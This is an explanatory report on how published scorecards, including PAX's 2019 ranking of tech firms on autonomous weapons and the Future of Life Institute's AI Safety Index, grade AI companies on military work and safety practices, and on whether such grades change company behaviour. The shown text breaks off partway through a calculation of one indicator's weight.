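# Published corporate scorecards as pressure on AI companies' military and safety choices

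## What is a corporate scorecard, and how could it change a company?

A corporate scorecard is a published comparison that grades or ranks named companies against stated criteria. *Shamed and Able* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2007) traces the practice to nineteenth-century credit reports and cites a count of more than 183 public lists, in 38 countries, that rate or rank companies on matters such as leadership and employee relations. Campaign groups, research institutes and universities now also grade developers of artificial intelligence (AI) on their military ties, weapons-relevant work and safety practices. For example, the Dutch peace organisation PAX ranked technology companies on autonomous weapons in 2019, and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, gives AI developers letter grades in its AI Safety Index.

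The publishers cannot order a company to do anything. They hope that customers, employees, investors and lawmakers will act on the grades, and that companies will change to avoid a bad grade.

### Kinds of scorecard

Some scorecards grade against a fixed standard. Since 1997, restaurants in Los Angeles County have had to display an A, B or C in the window, based on an inspector's 100-point checklist that takes points off for rodent droppings or unwashed hands. Because the standard is fixed, every restaurant could earn an A. *The Political Economy of Transparency* (Fung, Weil and colleagues, 2004) uses these grades as its model of a system that works.

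When a scorecard ranks companies against each other, only one can come first, and a company that improves can still fall if its rivals improve faster. This keeps pressure on companies to improve, but the best company in a careless industry ranks first even if it is careless too.

A pledge tracker checks whether companies have done what they publicly promised, when no law or contract required them to. Companies find it hard to dispute a standard they signed. The weakness of this approach is that a company that promised nothing cannot fail the check.

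Other publishers only name offenders. A blacklist gives no credit for good conduct, so a listed company can improve its standing only by getting off the list, and a company that narrowly avoids the list feels little pressure. Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *Introduction*, a study of scorecards for states, treat the Financial Action Task Force's blacklist and the World Bank's Ease of Doing Business Index as versions of one tool. They argue that its power comes mainly from repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their reputation. If companies respond the same way, a list published once should put less pressure on them than one published every year.

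### The choices inside a grade

A company's overall score doesn't show the many decisions behind it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) explains its scoring in full, so it is a useful example. It covers the 16 companies that signed eight voluntary commitments with the White House in 2023 and 2024. The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. Two researchers separately scored all 480 pairs of company and indicator. They agreed on 75.6 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent.

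Wang and colleagues accepted as evidence only what the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024, and left out leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They thought this fairer because each company then controls its own score. It also means that a company gets no points for anything it keeps private. Eleven of the 16 companies got nothing for protecting their model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy), though Wang and colleagues accept that a company may have security reasons for not disclosing its protections. Much military work is secret, so a company's grade on it can depend on how missing information is treated. A company that discloses nothing does badly on a scorecard that rewards disclosure, but does well on a list that names only proven offenders.

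A scorecard can give some topics more weight than others even when nobody sets the weights. Each of the 30 indicators counts the same, but seven concern public reporting and only two concern rewards for outsiders who find flaws, so public reporting counts three and a half times as much. Companies can also earn points on indicators that do not apply to them. Fourteen companies received full marks for watermarking audio and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. If a company has 11 points out of 30, and four of those points come from indicators that do not apply, it scores 37 percent. Without those four indicators, it would have 7 out of 26, or 27 percent.

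The team also gave companies credit for a good step even when they did something else that worked against it. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-safety organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. A stricter grader could justify withholding the point.

### What counts as weapons work

Anyone who grades military ties must also decide what to count. Much of what AI companies sell is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses. Image recognition can sort holiday photographs or find vehicles in drone footage, and the same cloud computing service can run payroll for a supermarket or an army. A company can therefore supply a weapons programme without making anything that looks like a weapon, and graders differ on how far along the supply chain to look.

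A lethal autonomous weapon selects and attacks human targets without meaningful human control. The term excludes a drone whose remote operator chooses each target, and some autonomous weapons use no AI at all, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. Diplomats use a wider description. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the United Nations expert group on the subject, covers any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without a human operator intervening in those tasks. This includes systems that target objects and systems for which a human set the target's parameters beforehand.

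The expert group's chair told a preparatory meeting for the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* that the group had adopted its final text by consensus on 4 September 2026. In a United Nations transcript of the closing negotiations, the chair explains that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. By that test, a supplier can't defend a system by saying it was designed for human supervision if the system can also run without any.

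The general laws of war apply to autonomous weapons, but no treaty specifically covers them. The International Committee of the Red Cross supported the definition in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) but objected that the draft did not ban autonomous weapons that target people. In November 2026 the review conference agreed on two more years of work, without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). A publisher that marks a company down for working on these weapons is therefore applying its own standard, and the company may be able to reply truthfully that it has broken no law.

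### From a grade to a company's decision

Fung and colleagues describe a six-step "action cycle" through which published information changes an organisation. A disclosure system (1) gives the public new information (2). Users notice and consider it (3), and some of them act differently (4). The organisation notices and considers what its users did (5), then responds (6). The process can fail at any step. Fung and colleagues study disclosure that governments require by law. Private publishers are in a weaker position because they cannot compel a company to hand over facts.

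On this account, the Los Angeles restaurant grades work because they fit what diners and owners already do. Diners already prefer clean kitchens, see the grade at the door and can eat somewhere else. Owners soon notice the lost business. Reports of hospital errors did not have the same effect. Most patients ignored them and kept relying on their doctors and families, and location and insurance often left them little choice of hospital.

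A scorecard can change a company through an outside audience only if that audience sees the grade in time to use it, cares about what it measures, has an alternative to the company, and can hurt the company more than the disputed work benefits it. Suppose a cloud company earns $40 million a year from a military contract, and a bad grade costs it $3 million in cancelled subscriptions. It will probably keep the contract, and it may also publish a statement of principles to win back some of the lost $3 million.

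A scorecard can influence a company through its buyers. A school choosing between two chatbots can take the one with the better safety grade, if the person placing the order knows about the grade and the safer product meets the school's needs. Buyer pressure is harder to apply to military ties because the customer for the disputed work is a defence ministry, which is unlikely to mind a low grade for military involvement and may even prefer a company that has one. The pressure has to come from the company's other customers, whose influence is proportional to what they spend.

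Employees can respond to a poor grade by leaving or protesting, and candidates can turn down offers. Fung and colleagues report that rules requiring employers to label hazardous substances had little impact, partly because workers had few other jobs to go to and little power to change their working conditions. An AI researcher with several offers is better placed, but the threat of leaving puts pressure on a company only if a rival has a better grade and the researcher is hard to replace.

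Investors can sell their shares, vote against management or refuse new money. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examines environmental ratings that exist to steer investors towards "socially responsible" companies. But selling shares does a company little harm if other investors buy them at the same price, and some investors may want the opposite of what the scorecard's publisher wants. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Favorable ESG Ratings Lead to More Socially Responsible Behavior?* (2022) describes financial analysts and institutional investors who penalised companies for good social ratings.

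**Lawmakers.** A legislature can penalize a company more severely than any group of customers could, and it does not need an alternative supplier to do so. It needs a majority, jurisdiction over the company, and a complaint specific enough to write into a statute. Campaigners often bring the scorecard's grades to legislators. Wang and colleagues cite a study that found a 2018 digital rights scorecard gave social movements readable, newsworthy information. Any resulting law binds the whole industry, including companies that the scorecard praised or left out.

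Executives may also respond to a scorecard simply because they dislike ranking low. Reactivity is the tendency of people and organisations to change their behaviour because someone is measuring them. *Rating the rankings* (Espeland and Sauder, 2009) reports it in American universities, where a change in rank can bring champagne and bonuses or emergency meetings and fear of dismissal, even though most educators criticise the ranking method. Pride is probably only part of the reason, because applicants and employers also follow the rankings. Chatterji and Toffel argue that a poor rating threatens a company's legitimacy, its standing as a business that behaves acceptably, and that the companies with the cheapest ways to improve will respond most. An executive who wants only to repair that standing can choose an inexpensive change, as long as it is visible.

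### Four rungs of change

A company's response to a scorecard can be as easy as posting a document on its website or as hard as leaving a defence contract, so it helps to sort responses into four levels.

| Rung | Example on military work | Example on safety |
|---|---|---|
| More disclosure | The company lists its military customers | It publishes the results of safety tests it already ran |
| A new written policy | It adopts a rule against lethal autonomous weapons | It adopts a safety framework, a document saying which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them |
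| A changed practice | It removes a targeting function from a product | It delays a release until a risk is under control |
| Revenue given up | It turns down or ends a contract | It withdraws a profitable product |

Disclosure has some value, since outsiders can check a claim only after a company has made it. But an organisation can improve its score without changing the outcome the score is meant to measure, as Weil, Graham and Fung (2013) point out in *Targeting Transparency*. Fung and colleagues note that total reported releases fell after American law made factories report their toxic emissions, but that some manufacturers only changed their definitions or estimating methods, and others may have switched to unlisted chemicals that were perhaps more toxic. A pledge tracker that accepts only company documents has the same weakness, because a company can gain a point just by publishing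 a new document.

A company reaches the highest rung only if it chooses to give up revenue, not if it loses a bid or its customer cancels the programme. Even when a company walks away from a contract and so changes its own conduct, the customer may still develop the weapon with another supplier.

### Why the order of events does not show cause

When a company changes after being graded, the grade may not be the cause, although publishers like to point to such changes. The company may instead be responding to a rival's actions, a staff protest or an accident that frightened the board, or it may be completing a plan from the previous year. Companies also tend to get bad grades when they are at a low point, and some would have recovered anyway, which statisticians call mean reversion.

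A comparison group helps most in measuring the effect of ratings. Chatterji and Toffel studied more than 650 American companies, using a large rating agency's decision to widen its coverage to companies that hadn't asked to be rated. The timing of these companies' first grades depended on the agency's expansion, not on anything they had just done. But companies with poor first grades still differ from the rest in other ways, including how many easy improvements they have left to make. Unrated companies may also respond when their peers are rated, a possibility that Sharkey and Bromley (2021) tested. If unrated companies improve because their rivals are under scrutiny, comparing them with rated companies will understate the ratings' effect.

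Only a few companies develop the most advanced AI models, and a scorecard may cover nearly all of them, leaving few unscored companies for comparison. Researchers could instead look within a single company and compare the practices a scorecard grades with those it ignores, or watch what happens when a publisher adds an indicator.

The timing of a change can help show whether a scorecard caused it, but it can mislead in both directions. A costly change made a week after a grade is published was almost certainly under way beforehand. A scorecard that companies know is coming, however, may affect them before it is published. According to Fung and colleagues, manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic pollution nearly a year before the public saw the first figures. Internal documents showing what managers discussed are better evidence, when available. A company's stated reason is weaker evidence,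 because most companies would rather credit their own values than admit to pressure.

Norvane, an invented developer, gets a D for safety on a university's scorecard in March, mainly because it has no published safety framework. In June parliament passes an act requiring every developer above a certain size to publish one by the end of the year. Norvane publishes its framework in December, and the next edition of the scorecard raises its grade to a B. Two developers of Norvane's size that no scorecard covers publish theirs in the same fortnight. A smaller company, which also got a D in March but falls below the act's threshold, publishes nothing. Norvane's board minutes, which surface later in a lawsuit, record discussion of the act's fines but contain no mention of the grade.

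The small company is an imperfect comparison, since it may have lacked the staff to write a framework, but the rest of the evidence suggests that the act caused Norvane's change. The scorecard could still deserve some credit if legislators relied on it when they drafted the act, but Norvane's B is not evidence that they did. If Norvane had also opened a whistleblowing channel in April, before the act and beyond its requirements, that smaller change would be a better place to look for the scorecard's influence.

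## How did the 2019 PAX ranking grade technology companies on autonomous weapons?

In August 2019 the Dutch peace organisation PAX published *Don't be evil*, which graded 50 technology companies from 12 countries on what they were doing to keep their products out of lethal autonomous weapons. PAX also campaigns on this issue, having co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants an international treaty against these weapons. The report was one of four from PAX on who might help develop them, and the other three covered states, arms makers, and universities and research institutes.

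### How PAX sorted the companies

PAX chose companies that worked in at least one of six fields: big tech, hardware, AI software and system integration, pattern recognition, autonomous or swarming aircraft, and ground robots. It sent each company a short questionnaire about its activities and policies, and added what it could find in public statements and military contracts. It then asked three questions about each company:

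1. Is it developing technology that could be relevant to lethal autonomous weapons?
2. Does it work on relevant military projects?
3. Has it committed to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons?

PAX chose the companies because they had relevant technology, so the first question could have distinguished very few of them, and the grade depended on the other two questions.

PAX's announcement of the results, *Major Tech Companies may be putting world at risk from Killer Robots*, defines the top and bottom classes. PAX rated a company "best practice" if it had clearly committed to ensuring that its technology would not be used to develop or produce autonomous weapons, and "high concern" if it had relevant technology and military projects but had made no such commitment.

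The middle class is less clearly defined. *Few Tech Firms Limit Autonomous Weapons* (Klare, 2019) describes it as companies with military work that either refused to answer the questionnaire or answered that this work did not include lethal autonomous weapons. By that description, a military supplier that refused to answer could fall into either of the two lower classes. PAX's scorecard of arms makers, published three months later, avoids this overlap by giving a company that did not reply "medium concern" only if PAX knew of no relevant work. If PAX applied the same rule to the technology companies, the classes were as follows.

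| Class | Rule | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | The company explained a commitment that keeps its technology out of lethal autonomous weapons | 7 | Google, SoftBank, VisionLabs, Animal Dynamics, General Robotics |
| Medium concern | It did relevant military work but answered that this did not include lethal autonomous weapons, or it had no known military work of this kind and gave no meaningful answer | 22 | Apple, Facebook, IBM |
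| High concern | It did relevant military work and gave no meaningful answer | 21 | Amazon, Microsoft, Intel, Palantir, Anduril |

The 2019 PAX ranking could give two companies different grades even if they sold the same image-recognition software to the same army. A company that ignored the questionnaire would get "high concern", while one that replied that none of its work involved lethal autonomous weapons would get "medium concern". Something close to this happened with IBM and Microsoft, two of the largest companies on the list. PAX announced that IBM was not building these weapons and that Microsoft "won't say", and it ranked IBM one class better.

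Companies in the top class, "best practice", could also do military work and sell weapons. General Robotics, an Israeli company in that class, makes the Dogo, a small remote-controlled robot armed with a pistol. Because a human operator fires the pistol, the Dogo is not a lethal autonomous weapon, and a company can sell it while keeping a firm policy against weapons that choose their own targets.

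### Why PAX graded answers

PAX wanted companies to state their limits publicly. Clingendael Spectator's *Don't Be Evil* (2019), which sets out PAX's case, argues that so much of this technology is dual-use that a company can contribute to an autonomous weapon without intending to. Its example is the HoloLens, a headset Microsoft designed for technicians, doctors and gamers. In November 2018 Microsoft won a $480 million contract to supply 100,000 headsets to the US military for training and combat. A company without a policy has not decided in advance when to refuse such requests.

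PAX also recommended that companies have an ethics committee assess each new project, write a ban on use in lethal autonomous weapons into their contracts, especially with defence ministries and arms producers, and ensure that staff know what they are working on and feel free to object. These measures affect a company's conduct more directly than a public statement does, but PAX required only a clear commitment for the top grade.

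Grading this way is practical because a Dutch charity cannot inspect Amazon's servers or read classified contracts, but it can ask a question and publish the reply. A public policy also gives employees and journalists something to hold the company to later. However, a company that wanted to leave the bottom class could have a lawyer draft two sentences, and PAX had few ways to check whether they were true. PAX also treated silence as a warning sign, although a company may decline a questionnaire because it is bound by secrecy or never answers campaigners.

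The objection seems stronger for the "medium concern" category than for "best practice". The "best practice" category at least produced commitments that outsiders could quote back to companies. A company could be rated "medium concern" if it gave a bare denial, or if it didn't reply and PAX knew of no military work, and those two cases mean quite different things.

PAX used much the same method on the arms industry, where the difficulty is easier to see. *Slippery Slope* (Slijper, 2019) rated four of 50 arms producers "best practice", 16 "medium concern" and 30 "high concern". Some companies said little in their replies. ST Engineering answered that it complied with Singapore's laws, United Nations sanctions and the country's treaty obligations, none of which specifically bans autonomous weapons. BAE Systems supported its "customers' view" that there should be human input over the use of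 force, which leaves the decision with the customer.

Under the arms scorecard's key, a company that explained how it ensured human control could qualify for either of the top two classes. Slijper elsewhere asks for "a clearly framed position or policy" in the top class, so the grade could depend on how clear PAX found a company's wording. The scorecard also left out other controversial weapons and the countries to which the companies export, so a producer with an excellent policy on human control would keep its grade even if it sold missiles to a government at war with its own citizens.

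### What the companies told PAX

The four "best practice" companies that PAX held up as examples had made promises of very different widths.

SoftBank, the Japanese technology group that then owned the robot maker Boston Dynamics, promised the most. It told PAX that it had no weapons business and did not intend to develop technologies "that could be used for military purposes". Read literally, that would rule out most robots, since an army can use almost any machine that walks or carries things. SoftBank described no procedure for keeping the promise.

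**VisionLabs**, a Russian pattern-recognition company, gave the answer that was easiest to check. It said that its contracts explicitly prohibited military use of its technology and that it monitored what its partners built with it. An outsider who obtained one of the contracts could confirm the first claim.

PAX's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and the tech sector* quotes Alex Caccia, chief executive of the British company Animal Dynamics, as saying that its charter and its relationship with Oxford University meant it would not "weaponize" its products or give them "kinetic" functions. This promise covers what the company does to its own machines, so it could still sell an unarmed drone to an army. Caccia also said that trying to halt the technical development of autonomy was futile, and he wanted governments to legislate against harmful uses.

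Google pointed to its 2018 AI Principles, which excluded weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It added that a formal review structure had since carried out more than 100 reviews of projects, products and deals. The other statements mostly lack such detail about practice. But Google did not say how many reviews had ended in a refusal, so the figure does not show whether the process had blocked anything.

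Amazon, Microsoft, Palantir, Anduril, Clarifai and AerialX did not reply to PAX's repeated requests to define their position. PAX's evidence against these companies varied widely, but it rated AerialX, Amazon and Microsoft all "high concern". AerialX, a Canadian company, made the DroneBullet, a small drone that identifies, tracks and rams other drones. According to Clingendael Spectator, the company was adding a warhead to turn it into a loitering munition, a weapon that waits in the air for a target. Amazon and Microsoft worked on recognition software, drones and cloud infrastructure, and were bidding for JEDI, a $10 billion contract to run the Pentagon's cloud computing.

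Some of the press coverage went further than the evidence. PAX's headline said that major companies "may be" putting the world at risk. *Amazon, Microsoft, 'putting world at risk of killer AI'* (Ahmed, 2019), an AFP report, dropped the "may" and opened by saying that Amazon, Microsoft and Intel were putting the world at risk "through killer robot development". PAX had found that these companies did relevant military work and had not ruled out lethal autonomous weapons, but had not found that they were building them. An article in International Business Times stayed closer to what PAX had measured. It called the survey "vitally important" and said that Amazon, Microsoft and Palantir lacked a comprehensive policy to prevent their technology from being used in such weapons.

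This coverage did put the grades in front of a wide audience. What the companies did next is a separate matter.

### Google's principles, before and after

Google was the best-known company in the top class, and PAX cited it as proof that a large company could set limits on its military work. After thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to interpret drone video, Google decided not to renew the contract and published its AI Principles in June 2018, 14 months before the scorecard came out. The grade can still be accurate, but because PAX did not cause these changes, it is not evidence that scorecards work.

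The principles were narrower than their reputation. They listed four kinds of application that Google would not pursue:

- technologies that cause or are likely to cause overall harm
- weapons and other technologies made mainly to injure people
- surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms
- technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights

Google's 2018 policy allowed a good deal of military business. The company said at the time that it would keep working with governments and the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity, training, and search and rescue. In 2021, Google and Amazon won Project Nimbus, a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government worth about $1.2 billion. In December 2022, Google won a share of a large Pentagon cloud contract.

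On 4 February 2025 Google removed the whole list. James Manyika, a senior vice-president, and Demis Hassabis, who heads the company's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, explained the new principles in a blog post published with Google's yearly report on responsible AI. They wrote that there was a global competition for AI leadership in an increasingly complex geopolitical landscape, and that democracies should lead AI development. They said companies and governments that share democratic values should work together on AI that protects people, promotes growth and supports national security.

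Google's new principles no longer include specific rules on weapons or surveillance. They have three headings: bold innovation, responsible development and deployment, and collaborative progress. Google now commits to proceeding where it judges that the likely benefits substantially outweigh the foreseeable risks, with human oversight and in line with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

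Google withdrew the text that PAX had quoted as an example of good practice, which makes the company harder to grade. Under the old rule, an outsider who found Google building a targeting system could say that it had broken its commitment. Now Google can reply that it weighed the benefits and risks and found the project acceptable, and nobody outside the company can see how it did so. Removing the rule does not show that Google has started making weapons, and its commitment to international law remains.

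Tech Policy Press offers a commercial explanation for such reversals across the industry: companies made their earlier promises partly to protect businesses that relied on people's data and trust, and the promises lost their value as the companies turned to national security. Consistent with this explanation, the US defence department has since announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI to develop advanced AI for national security. But Google had sold to the Pentagon before 2025 too, and Manyika and Hassabis gave geopolitics as the reason for its reversal, so the contracts alone do not establish why Google acted when it did.

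If PAX applied its 2019 rules to Google today, Google would lose the main basis for its top grade. It could still get "medium concern" if it told PAX that its military work did not include lethal autonomous weapons.

### The other companies since 2019

SoftBank's grade became outdated for a different reason. In 2021 it sold control of Boston Dynamics to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, so its answer to PAX no longer covered the robots that had made the answer interesting. SoftBank's promise would not apply to them under Hyundai unless Hyundai adopted it. Another Hyundai subsidiary, Hyundai Rotem, makes tanks and other armoured vehicles and develops unmanned weapon systems.

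In October 2022, Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots. Fortune (2022) reports that the companies did not necessarily oppose armed robots and objected mainly to private citizens and companies arming them. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots noted that the pledge did not rule out working with armed forces and seemed to apply only to "advanced mobility general-purpose robots" and their software. The pledge came three years after PAX's scorecard and addressed a different subject, and no evidence connects the two.

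There is little public evidence on whether VisionLabs and Animal Dynamics kept to what they had told PAX. This is as much a weakness of their answers as of the later record. Contract clauses and company charters bind only if someone can inspect them, and neither company promised to report on its compliance.

Amazon and Microsoft, the best-known companies in PAX's bottom class, "high concern", did well in the defence market. Microsoft won the Pentagon's JEDI contract in October 2019, two months after PAX published its grades. The Pentagon cancelled the contract in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon, and in December 2022 divided its replacement, worth up to $9 billion, among Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. PAX had placed Google in its top class.

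Microsoft's headset work also grew, with the US Army agreeing in 2021 to a deal worth up to about $22 billion over ten years. The headsets had technical trouble, and Anduril took over the programme in 2025. Palantir became the main software supplier for Project Maven, which Google had left. PAX had placed Facebook, now Meta, in its middle category. In November 2024 Meta allowed US defence agencies and their contractors to use its Llama models, whose licence had until then barred military use.

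This shows that a bad grade did little to put off these companies' military customers, but not that it helped the companies. They would very probably have won the same contracts without it.

In September 2025, Microsoft cut off cloud and AI services to a unit of the Israeli defence ministry, after *The Guardian* reported that Israeli military intelligence was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. This was a change in practice, a much bigger step than publishing a new policy. But it followed that reporting and protests by staff, and it concerned surveillance, which PAX had not graded in 2019.

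### The 2018 pledge

PAX's first recommendation was that companies commit publicly to not contributing to lethal autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute, which later created the AI Safety Index, had published a pledge of this kind in July 2018. Its signatories promised not to take part in or support the development, manufacture, trade or use of these weapons. By the time of PAX's scorecard, Clingendael Spectator counted more than 240 companies and organisations and more than 3,200 individuals among them. Google DeepMind and its three founders signed.

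The pledge requires no reporting or inspections, and no audit has established how well the signatories as a group have kept it. A breach would also be hard to prove, because the pledge covers only weapons that kill without meaningful human control. A signatory can sell software that finds targets and recommends strikes as long as a person approves each one. Hassabis, who signed in 2018, therefore did not break the pledge when he helped announce the end of Google's much wider ban in 2025. The pledge outlasted that ban, perhaps because it ruled out so little of what defence customers were asking for.

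### When PAX returned to the subject

In June 2026, PAX and Privacy International, a British charity that campaigns on surveillance, published *When algorithms go to war*, which covers 17 companies. They are makers of computing hardware such as Nvidia and IBM, the large technology groups, Anduril and Palantir, and the five largest arms producers. At least seven were on the 2019 list under their present or former names: Google's parent Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Anduril and Palantir.

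The two organisations present the report as an overview of military contracts with company profiles. Their summary contains no new grades, so there is no official measure of which companies have risen or fallen since 2019. The selection of companies would also make a poor scorecard, because the organisations deliberately weighted it towards the biggest ones.

They also don't claim in the summary that the 2019 scorecard had any effect. One of their key findings, that companies "have abandoned their own ethical and legal red lines", suggests otherwise. PAX asked companies in 2019 to draw such lines, and Google has since removed the one PAX praised most.

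There is no documented case of a company changing its policy or giving up a contract because of the 2019 scorecard. The only effect that can be confidently traced to PAX is disclosure, the weakest kind. In reply to PAX's questions, Google gave its figure of 100 reviews and VisionLabs described its contracts, and PAX published both answers. But the companies were describing arrangements they already had.

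The report may have had undocumented influence, for example if a manager read it and quietly turned down a project. But PAX did not publish the scorecard yearly, which gave companies little reason to respond. When Google dropped its ban in 2025, no new edition was due that could lower its grade.

In the 2026 report, PAX and Privacy International also warn that AI decision-support systems, which propose targets to a human commander, compress the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each proposal is formally in control but may have no real chance to disagree. The 2019 questions would have missed this problem, because a company that supplied such a system could truthfully have told PAX that it did not build lethal autonomous weapons, and so moved out of the bottom class. The two organizations now call for binding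 international rules on military AI and on the companies that supply it.

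## How does the AI Safety Index grade military use and safety?

The AI Safety Index grades developers of advanced AI on how they manage the risks of their systems. The Future of Life Institute published the first edition in November 2024 and now aims for two a year. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Summer 2026 edition, came out in July. It is the fourth edition and the first to include an indicator on military use. The institute's home page listed no newer edition on 2 December 2026.

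The Index is repeated, unlike PAX's one-off ranking, so companies can prepare for their next grade. It also gives each company a short list of recommendations, which the Future of Life Institute describes on the edition's web page as ways to raise future scores with "relatively modest effort".

### From evidence to a grade

The institute's staff gather the evidence, and outside experts use it to assign grades. For the Summer 2026 edition, the staff collected evidence up to 3 June on 37 indicators in six domains.

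| Domain | Indicators | What it covers | Best grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 6 | Tests for dangerous capabilities, by the company and by outsiders | C+ |
| Current Harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks, privacy, watermarking, safety incidents, military use | B- |
| Safety Frameworks | 4 | The quality of the company's published safety framework | B- |
| Existential Safety | 4 | Plans and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities | D+ |
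| Governance and Accountability | 4 | Company structure and whistleblowing | B |
| Information Sharing | 10 | Disclosure, voluntary commitments and lobbying | B+ |

Most of the evidence is public: companies' safety reports and policies, research papers, benchmark results and news stories. The institute's staff also emailed each company a survey on 20 April. It had 35 questions by the institute's count, though the printed form has 34. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai answered it, but Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not.

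The staff arrange all this in grading sheets, which define each indicator, explain why it matters and give the facts about each company. The sheets also summarise relevant laws, and include a section on Chinese regulation so that reviewers don't judge Chinese companies by American habits, such as publishing voluntary commitments.

Seven reviewers then grade the companies. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Sneha Revanur, who founded the youth advocacy group Encode. Each reviewer covers only the domains that match their expertise and gives each company one letter grade per domain, using a written scale that describes each grade from A to F. The institute sets no weights for the indicators within a domain, so a reviewer can treat one as decisive and ignore another.

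Letter grades convert to numbers as they do at American universities, from 4.0 for an A and 3.0 for a B down to 0 for an F. A plus or minus moves the number by 0.3. The institute averages the reviewers' grades for each domain, then averages the six domain scores to get the overall score. Nobody grades the indicators separately, so no company has a published grade for military use.

### The scores

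The table compares the latest results with those in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published seven months earlier.

| Company | Overall, Winter 2025 | Overall, Summer 2026 | Current Harms, Winter 2025 | Current Harms, Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) | C- | C |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) | C | C |
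| Meta | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- |
| Z.ai | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) | D | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) | D+ | C- |
| xAI | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) | D+ | D- |
| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 (F) | not graded | F |

Letter grades and ranks exaggerate some of these changes. OpenAI lost only 0.03 points, but that took it below the 2.3 needed for a C+, although one line of the 2026 report still lists it with a C+. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had improved from sixth place to fourth. Meta's score rose, but it would have placed fourth even with its old score, because xAI and Z.ai both fell below 1.10.

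### The military indicator

The institute added two indicators to Current Harms for the Summer 2026 edition. One covers how companies respond to serious safety incidents. The other, "Military Use of AI", covers how far a company supplies, partners on or develops AI for military purposes such as targeting, surveillance or battlefield decision support, and what policies, transparency and safeguards govern that work.

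These two parts can conflict. One company might sell a lot to armed forces under strict published limits, while another sells little and sets no limits. The institute doesn't explain which deserves the better grade. The domain's grading scale doesn't resolve this either, because it covers safety failures, resistance to attack and control of serious harms but doesn't mention military work. A reviewer who thinks all weapons work is harmful and one who objects only to weak safeguards could both follow the instructions and give different grades.

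The AI Safety Index includes about four pages of evidence on military use. For each company, it lists known military deals by date and then summarises the company's latest public position. The Index warns that some entries come from contracts and company announcements, while others rely on press reports or allegations that the company disputes. The entry for Mistral, a French company, relies mostly on contracts and company announcements. Defence brings in 10 to 15 percent of Mistral's revenue, and its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, has said that "Choices about deployment and usage are not our business." The entries on the Chinese companies rely largely on accusations by the US government, which Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny.

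Anthropic's entry is harder to grade. The company has supplied American intelligence and defence agencies since late 2024. In February 2026 it refused the Pentagon's demand for terms allowing "any lawful use" of its models. It wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk, a label that restricts a supplier's part in defence contracts.

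The same entry cites reporting by *The Washington Post* that Anthropic's model Claude may have been involved in targeting a school in Minab, Iran. The strike, on 28 February 2026, killed 175 to 180 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied Claude's involvement, and the US military was still investigating when the institute stopped collecting evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Bloomberg that he did not know how the military had used the system. He added that the reported use "doesn't even violate our red lines", because a human had made the final decision.

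The institute says the reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic. They criticised its "questionable military engagements" and praised its red lines on matters such as domestic surveillance. Anthropic still received a B- for Current Harms, the best grade in the domain and higher than the C+ it had before the indicator existed. xAI and Mistral both failed the domain, but the reasons the reviewers gave were unrelated to defence. They cited sexualised images of real people, including minors, that users had made with xAI's chatbot Grok, and Mistral's poor benchmark results.

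The reviewers singled out only Anthropic, which had lost Pentagon business by insisting on limits. It is also the only company that the institute advised to strengthen its safeguards for military use. Mistral got no such advice, though its chief executive disclaims responsibility for what customers do with its models. The reviewers may have focused on Anthropic because of its reported link to a strike with many victims. They may also have marked other companies down for military work without saying so in writing, but outsiders can't check because the institute keeps individual grades confidential.

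The report's summary of military use, which many more people will read than the evidence sheets, also departs from them in places. It describes xAI as committed to deploying military AI "without ideological constraints", but the evidence sheet attributes that phrase to the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth. It also lists Anthropic and Google among companies that used to ban military applications, but the sheet on Anthropic records no earlier ban, and Google's 2018 principles did not rule out all military work.

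### What the indicator is worth

A simple calculation shows how little one indicator can move the overall score. Suppose that reviewers gave equal weight to all nine indicators in Current Harms, and that a company's mark for military use fell from A to F. It would lose 4.0 points on one indicator out of nine:

- Current Harms score: 4.0 ÷ 9 = 0.44 points lower
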